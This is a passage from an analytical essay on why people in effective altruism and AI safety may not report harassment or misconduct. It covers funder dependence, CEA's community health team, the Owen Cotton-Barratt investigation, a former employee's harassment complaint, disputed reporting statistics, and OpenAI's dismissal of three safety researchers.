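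But if the harasser persuades people who control half of her other opportunities, her expected loss rises to about 32 units, and she is again better off staying silent. A company job may also be a poor substitute if she joined a non-profit because she thinks the companies are building dangerous systems. By her own values, she might then have almost no outside option, even if a company offered her a generous salary.

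New donors should also reduce dependence on a few funders. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes none from large AI companies or their employees. Far more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger told Smith that the resulting wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though AI safety would receive only part of it.

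More money does not necessarily mean more independent funders. Some of the new donors are likely to give through Coefficient, which would increase the amount of money its staff control. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the new fortunes come from the same handful of AI companies. Those companies are also the main alternative employers for researchers. A researcher who reports a senior person at one of them might later have to ask that person's former colleagues for both jobs and grants.

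A dominant funder could also make reporting easier. Coefficient could require every organisation it supports to give staff access to an outside complaints service, and promise to keep paying anyone whose job disappeared because of a complaint. In a field with ten equal funders, several would have to agree before such a rule covered most of the money. A complaint about one of Coefficient's own grantmakers would still need to go to someone Coefficient does not pay.

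## What is known about reporting in effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can through their donations, research and careers. Many of them think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, so the movement shares donors, conferences and staff with AI safety, although many AI safety researchers do not belong to it.

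Most public evidence on reporting comes from the wider effective altruism movement rather than from AI safety itself, and it is about sexual harassment far more than bullying or research misconduct.

### The community health team

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, has a community health team that takes complaints about harassment, intimidation, dishonesty and other harm between members. According to Wise (2022), *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, the team can talk to the accused, bar him from CEA's conferences, warn the organisers of his local group, or advise against giving him certain roles. It cannot discipline staff at other organisations, so a complaint may affect someone's place in the community but not his job. The team is also not CEA's own HR department (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

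Wise summarised cases from a twelve-month period, roughly 2021. She counted 19, but her list has 20 entries. Only a few clearly involve sexual misconduct. Others include a speaker who seemed to have exaggerated his achievements and a local group that wanted advice on readmitting someone who had committed a serious crime while mentally ill. The team barred two people from conferences, and the moderators of a Facebook group, including Wise, removed a third person from it.

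Several people who came forward did not want the team to do much. One had experienced unwanted touching and did not want the person responsible to know about the complaint. Another described a sexual assault from years earlier but did not want the team to remove or name the perpetrator. A third wanted no action after a bad experience at a meeting. These cases fit Cortina and Berdahl's observation that many targets do not want an investigation or punishment.

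Wise keeps such confidences even when a complaint alarms her. She argues that breaking one might solve the immediate problem but would make people less willing to come forward in future. Her approach resembles the US military's restricted reports, except that she sometimes takes quiet steps, such as refusing the accused a place at a conference without telling him what he is accused of. A critic of her post replied that acting on accusations the accused never hears will eventually repeat the injustices that legal procedures exist to prevent. Wise accepts that these steps are unfair if the concern is false, and she tries to limit the damage by keeping them private.

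Grantmakers appear in three of the 2021 cases. In one, a funder had heard a vague rumour of misconduct. Wise traced it, found that the concern was less serious than it had sounded, and got permission to tell the funder. Talking to funders can clear someone's name, but it can also make people afraid to approach the team.

In the discussion of her post, a community member quoted a 2021 email in which Wise said that funders asked for her impressions of people, so it was hard to keep complaints to CEA separate from what funders heard. Wise replied that she would not pass on confidential details but would probably give a funder a general impression. She was unsure whether this had ever happened and thought she needed a clearer policy. The response was that people could not feel safe talking to someone who also evaluated them. This is only one exchange, but it links funding to reluctance to report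 more directly than the two best-known cases do.

The team's current rules treat anyone who controls a major part of its funding as a conflict of interest. If someone complains about such a person, the team consults CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside second opinion. The rule is sensible, but it offers less protection if CEA's leaders depend on the same funder.

People may also stay silent because they expect the community health team to protect members who do valuable work. In 2023 the team's website described a healthy community as a means to a better world, and several readers asked whether an accused person's usefulness would affect the response. Catherine Low, a member of the team, answered that someone who had committed a serious offence such as assault would not be welcome at CEA's events, however valuable their work. The team had made about five exceptions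 in seven years, either because the victim did not want action or because the assault was long ago and the person no longer seemed dangerous.

Low said that if the conduct was minor, or the team had only rumours, a grantmaker or conference organiser could go ahead if they saw a lot of value in the person. The team would then try to reduce the risk, for example by talking to the person or suggesting changes to the project. This is reasonable for a clumsy remark, but if several targets refuse to let the team use their accounts, a serious pattern of harassment may look like a rumour to everyone else.

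### The complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Owen Cotton-Barratt was a board member of Effective Ventures UK, one of two linked charities that then housed CEA. Chana Messinger, the community health team's interim head at the time, wrote that someone gave Wise information in 2021 about possible misconduct by Cotton-Barratt a few years earlier. In 2023, TIME published an article about sexual harassment in effective altruism that described him without naming him. Wise then told the full boards about his conduct, and he resigned that February.

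The boards of Effective Ventures (EV) commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and published their conclusions in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (2024). They found that Owen Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this upset several of them. They also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. Cotton-Barratt said the finding about continued contact confused him, but he accepted that the findings as a whole gave a broadly accurate impression and said he deeply regretted his actions.

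This was not a case in which everyone stayed silent. The team received multiple reports about Cotton-Barratt, and Wise told him that his behaviour was inappropriate, but some of the similar incidents happened after that. The boards thought the team had handled some reports reasonably and others badly:

- Wise was a friend of his, and there was no formal way to pass the case to a colleague.
- The team had no clear rule about when to inform the boards.
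- Wise's manager knew only part of what she had heard.
- The team did not try hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women.

The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before taking part again. They found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, and took no disciplinary action against the community health team. Wise had told two board members about some of her concerns, but she had spoken to them in their other roles. She later wrote that she had not properly thought about Cotton-Barratt's position on the board.

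Dependence fits the facts better than other reasons for silence. The boards described important differences in power, some formal, and noted that some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. This could explain why somebody waited years to come forward, but the boards did not publish the women's reasons, partly to protect their anonymity.

The case also gave later targets reason to think that complaining would be futile. A woman who knew that Wise had already spoken to him, and then experienced the same behaviour, could reasonably doubt that another conversation would help.

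Having to be the first to report seems to have mattered less, since Wise already had several complaints about him. She mishandled them, and an escrow run by one trusted official could fail in the same way. The team has since begun assigning more than one person to difficult cases. In one recent case, two staff members wrote down their questions and proposals separately before comparing them. The team was also developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about people with power over it.

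The boards' findings do not mention fear of losing funding, but the boards withheld so much detail that this is only weak evidence that the fear was absent. One forum commenter thought the women interviewed by TIME had insisted on anonymity because a few people, mostly men, controlled funding and jobs. This is second-hand, and it does not separate dependence on others for funding from dependence on them for jobs, which may have very different effects.

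The public discussion might also deter targets from reporting. Some members vouched for Cotton-Barratt in comments under the boards' statement. One of them argued that his conduct came from social clumsiness and that people needed an accurate picture to prevent future harm. Another reader asked whether such comments would encourage women to speak up. The defenders may have been right about his motives, but a woman reading the thread would learn that people she knew might defend a man she accused.

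### The former employee's account

In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (February 2026), Fran, a former member of CEA's events team, writes that senior staff knew of harassment against her before she did. By her account, a colleague she calls "Riley" produced a document in November 2024 with sexual content about her and speculation about her mental health. He sent it to five people, including the chief executive and a member of HR. The chief operating officer read it later, and by the end of the case at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 had seen it.

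None of the recipients reported Riley's document. One told Fran about it informally, read parts of it aloud and repeatedly asked her not to let HR know. Fran contacted the community health team, which tried to help, but CEA regarded the document as a matter for HR. She heard nothing more. In August 2025, nine months after Riley wrote the document, Fran made a formal complaint to CEA's legal team.

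Outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment, although CEA's own legal team had conducted the interviews. CEA ordered Riley and Fran not to have contact with each other but let both keep working in the same office and attending the same events. Staff suggested that they take different walking routes and eat at different times. Fran resigned and appealed to the board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He concluded that the document was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

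After the appeal, CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, apologised to Fran in writing. Riley had left by then, and CEA had hired an experienced HR manager. Fran and CEA agreed a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which left her free to publish her account. She cannot tell whether CEA's response changed because of the second investigation or because she had said she would write about the case.

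In his public reply, Robinson apologised again and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes and that he had too. Riley had gone to HR to complain about a colleague's behaviour, and Robinson said that staff had focused so much on assessing that complaint confidentially and avoiding retaliation against Riley that they failed to recognise and investigate the harmful material in the document. He said that CEA should have investigated without waiting for Fran to ask, and that legal limits prevented him from saying more.

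Fran found this explanation illogical, because Riley had sent the document to people outside HR and it contained several pages about her. HR had a duty to treat Riley's own complaint fairly, but it could have removed the material about Fran and opened a separate case without punishing him for complaining.

In most cases researchers study, the difficulty is getting information to someone with the authority to act, but here the chief executive and HR had it from the start. If Robinson is right, they failed at an early step, which was recognising the document as harassment. The colleague who told Fran seems to have recognised that something was wrong, but she was afraid of getting into trouble. Fran also says that senior colleagues seemed unwilling to disagree with HR, the lawyers or the leadership on her behalf.

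Fran, the target, delayed for different reasons. She no longer trusted HR, had not seen the document and was already under great strain. She had also watched senior staff do nothing for months, so she had good reason to expect little from a complaint. Her director, whom she told about the complaint, supported her and pushed for an outside review.

A duty to report did not prevent any of this. CEA's policy already required managers to take appropriate steps when they saw suspected harassment, and threatened discipline if they did not. According to Fran, CEA never investigated the managers who had read the document, because it wanted to finish quickly for her benefit. A duty to report is unlikely to overcome staff's deference or fear if they expect nobody to enforce it.

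Neither Fran nor Robinson mentions fear of a funder. Everything Fran describes could have happened at an organisation without a dominant funder, because the people who failed to act were her employer's managers, lawyers and HR staff. CEA may have worried about its reputation with donors, but neither account shows that it did.

### Do few complaints mean little harassment?

Fran's account also led to comments about whether effective altruism has an unusually bad harassment problem. Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, argued that many members talk as if it does, without good evidence. He judged that three to six of the cases in Wise's list clearly involved sexual misconduct and divided that number by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 members. He compared the result with figures from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, and with a survey of women at work.

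| Group | What the figure counts | Share per year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Sexual misconduct cases handled by the team | 0.03–0.13% |
| Three US universities | Disclosures to the office responsible | 0.6–2% |
| Three US universities | Formal investigations | 0.09–0.17% |
| Women in US workplaces | Harassment, estimated from a survey | About 1–5% |

Young saw three possible explanations. The movement might treat women badly and suppress complaints, it might be about as good as other communities, or it might be better. He wanted more data but was unconvinced that the movement was unusually bad. He wrote that if he saw the same figures for another community, he would guess that it was better than most.

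Nobody knows the reporting rate in effective altruism, so the figures do not support that guess. Suppose there were six cases among 4,700 members, the top of Young's range, and each involved one target. The table shows what share of members would have experienced sexual misconduct that year if they reported it as often as people in other studies did.

| Assumed reporting rate | Group with that rate | Share of members affected |
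|---|---|---|
| 25% | Employees in general | 0.5% |
| 6% | University faculty and staff | 2.1% |
| 2.2% | Students in the Texas system | 5.8% |

The same six complaints could therefore come from a community with either less or more harassment than the average US workplace. Young himself gave the example of Durham University, which ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported sexual assaults for several years because it had made them easier to report.

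Some commenters objected that Young had compared unlike things, and one likened this to comparing poverty across countries that use different poverty lines. The team's cases are closer to university disclosures than to formal investigations, since many ended in a conversation or in advice. The movement's rate is about 5 to 67 times lower than the rate of university disclosures. This gap could mean that harassment is much rarer in the movement or that people are much less likely to tell the team about it.

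Differences between the institutions could also produce much of the gap. Mandatory reporting increases the number of disclosures at most US universities. A student may live on campus all year, while a member of effective altruism may meet other members only at a conference or a monthly dinner. Complaints about colleagues often go to an employer instead of the community health team. The year 2021 may also have been unusual because the pandemic moved many events online, although Wise thought the period was fairly typical.

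The most informative reply came from a commenter who had attended about ten effective altruism conferences. At more than half of them, the commenter said, other attendees had made unwelcome advances, such as flirtatious messages on the conference app or meetings that turned out to be about personal matters. This had never happened at the roughly 20 other professional conferences the commenter had attended. The commenter had not reported any of the advances to the community health team.

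Some of the commenter's reasons also appeared in the Antarctic survey. Each incident felt minor, and reporting seemed more trouble than it was worth. The commenter also wanted to stay on good terms with some of the people involved. But the main reason was uncertainty about the rules. Effective altruism is both a social circle and a professional network, and the people making advances were usually more established in it, so the commenter assumed their behaviour was acceptable.

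This is the second of the five steps before a report, deciding whether the conduct is wrong. A clear rule against using the conference app to flirt might help someone who stops at this step, but more independent investigators would do little. The commenter thought things had improved in recent years, partly because the team had clarified such rules. Funding again plays no visible part, although people who want to stay on good terms with others in a small field may be partly concerned about future jobs or grants.

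One person's experience cannot establish a rate either. Another commenter in the discussion of *EA sexual harassment* had found it easy to report a minor concern. Someone who had worked in Washington found harassment far more routine there, and praised CEA's events team for acting on a supplier's behaviour that she had not thought to report. Fran has said that women in the movement told her about harassment they had not reported to the community health team. In the same discussion, she recalled saying several times that she did not suspect effective altruism was particularly worse than other communities, but she was no longer sure. She found it more useful to ask what was going wrong and how to fix it.

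Even a reliable average for effective altruism as a whole might not apply to AI safety. One commenter suggested that harassment could be more common in AI circles or around San Francisco than elsewhere in the movement. Eight women told a journalist that harassment and abuse were distressingly common among rationalists (a related community focused on improving reasoning), effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Their accounts are a reason to investigate, but eight interviews cannot show how common harassment is or how often people report it.

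### The missing survey

An anonymous survey could settle much of this dispute by asking people what they had experienced and whether they had reported it. One reader survey, which a commenter cited before Young's post, found that 18 per cent of women who identified with effective altruism had experienced sexual harassment at work during their lives, compared with 20 per cent of other women. The figures for harassment outside work were 57 and 61 per cent. But those incidents could have happened outside the movement, or before the women had heard of it.

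In December 2023, at the request of the community health team, the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched the EA Climate and Harassment Survey, which was due to close on 1 January 2024. Rethink Priorities has published results from a general survey it ran at the same time, which covers topics such as trust in the movement's organisations. It does not seem to have published results from the harassment survey, so there is still no public reporting rate for effective altruism.

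The community health team had also begun a wider project on the experiences of women and gender minorities. Catherine Low wrote in 2023 that the team was open to finding that things were really bad or that they mostly weren't. The project eventually included about 40 interviews and an analysis of survey data, but Young found no published results in May 2026.

Publishing the results would help, but they would probably miss some of the people who matter most. A reader of Low's post pointed out that people who leave after a bad experience stop answering community surveys. The team could try to contact people who have stopped attending its conferences. It could also repeat the questions every few years to see whether its new procedures have made people more willing to report.

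### Staff at AI companies

Safety researchers at AI companies depend much less on charitable funders than people at small non-profits do, but their employer can dismiss them and may restrict whom they can tell about a problem.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

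The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

This dispute is about the risks of AI rather than harassment or invented data. The public statements do not show which side is right, so it is not a proven case of retaliation. But employees who have not seen the evidence may still become more cautious, because they cannot tell what the company allows. Clear written rules about what staff may tell outside evaluators would reduce that uncertainty whichever account is true.
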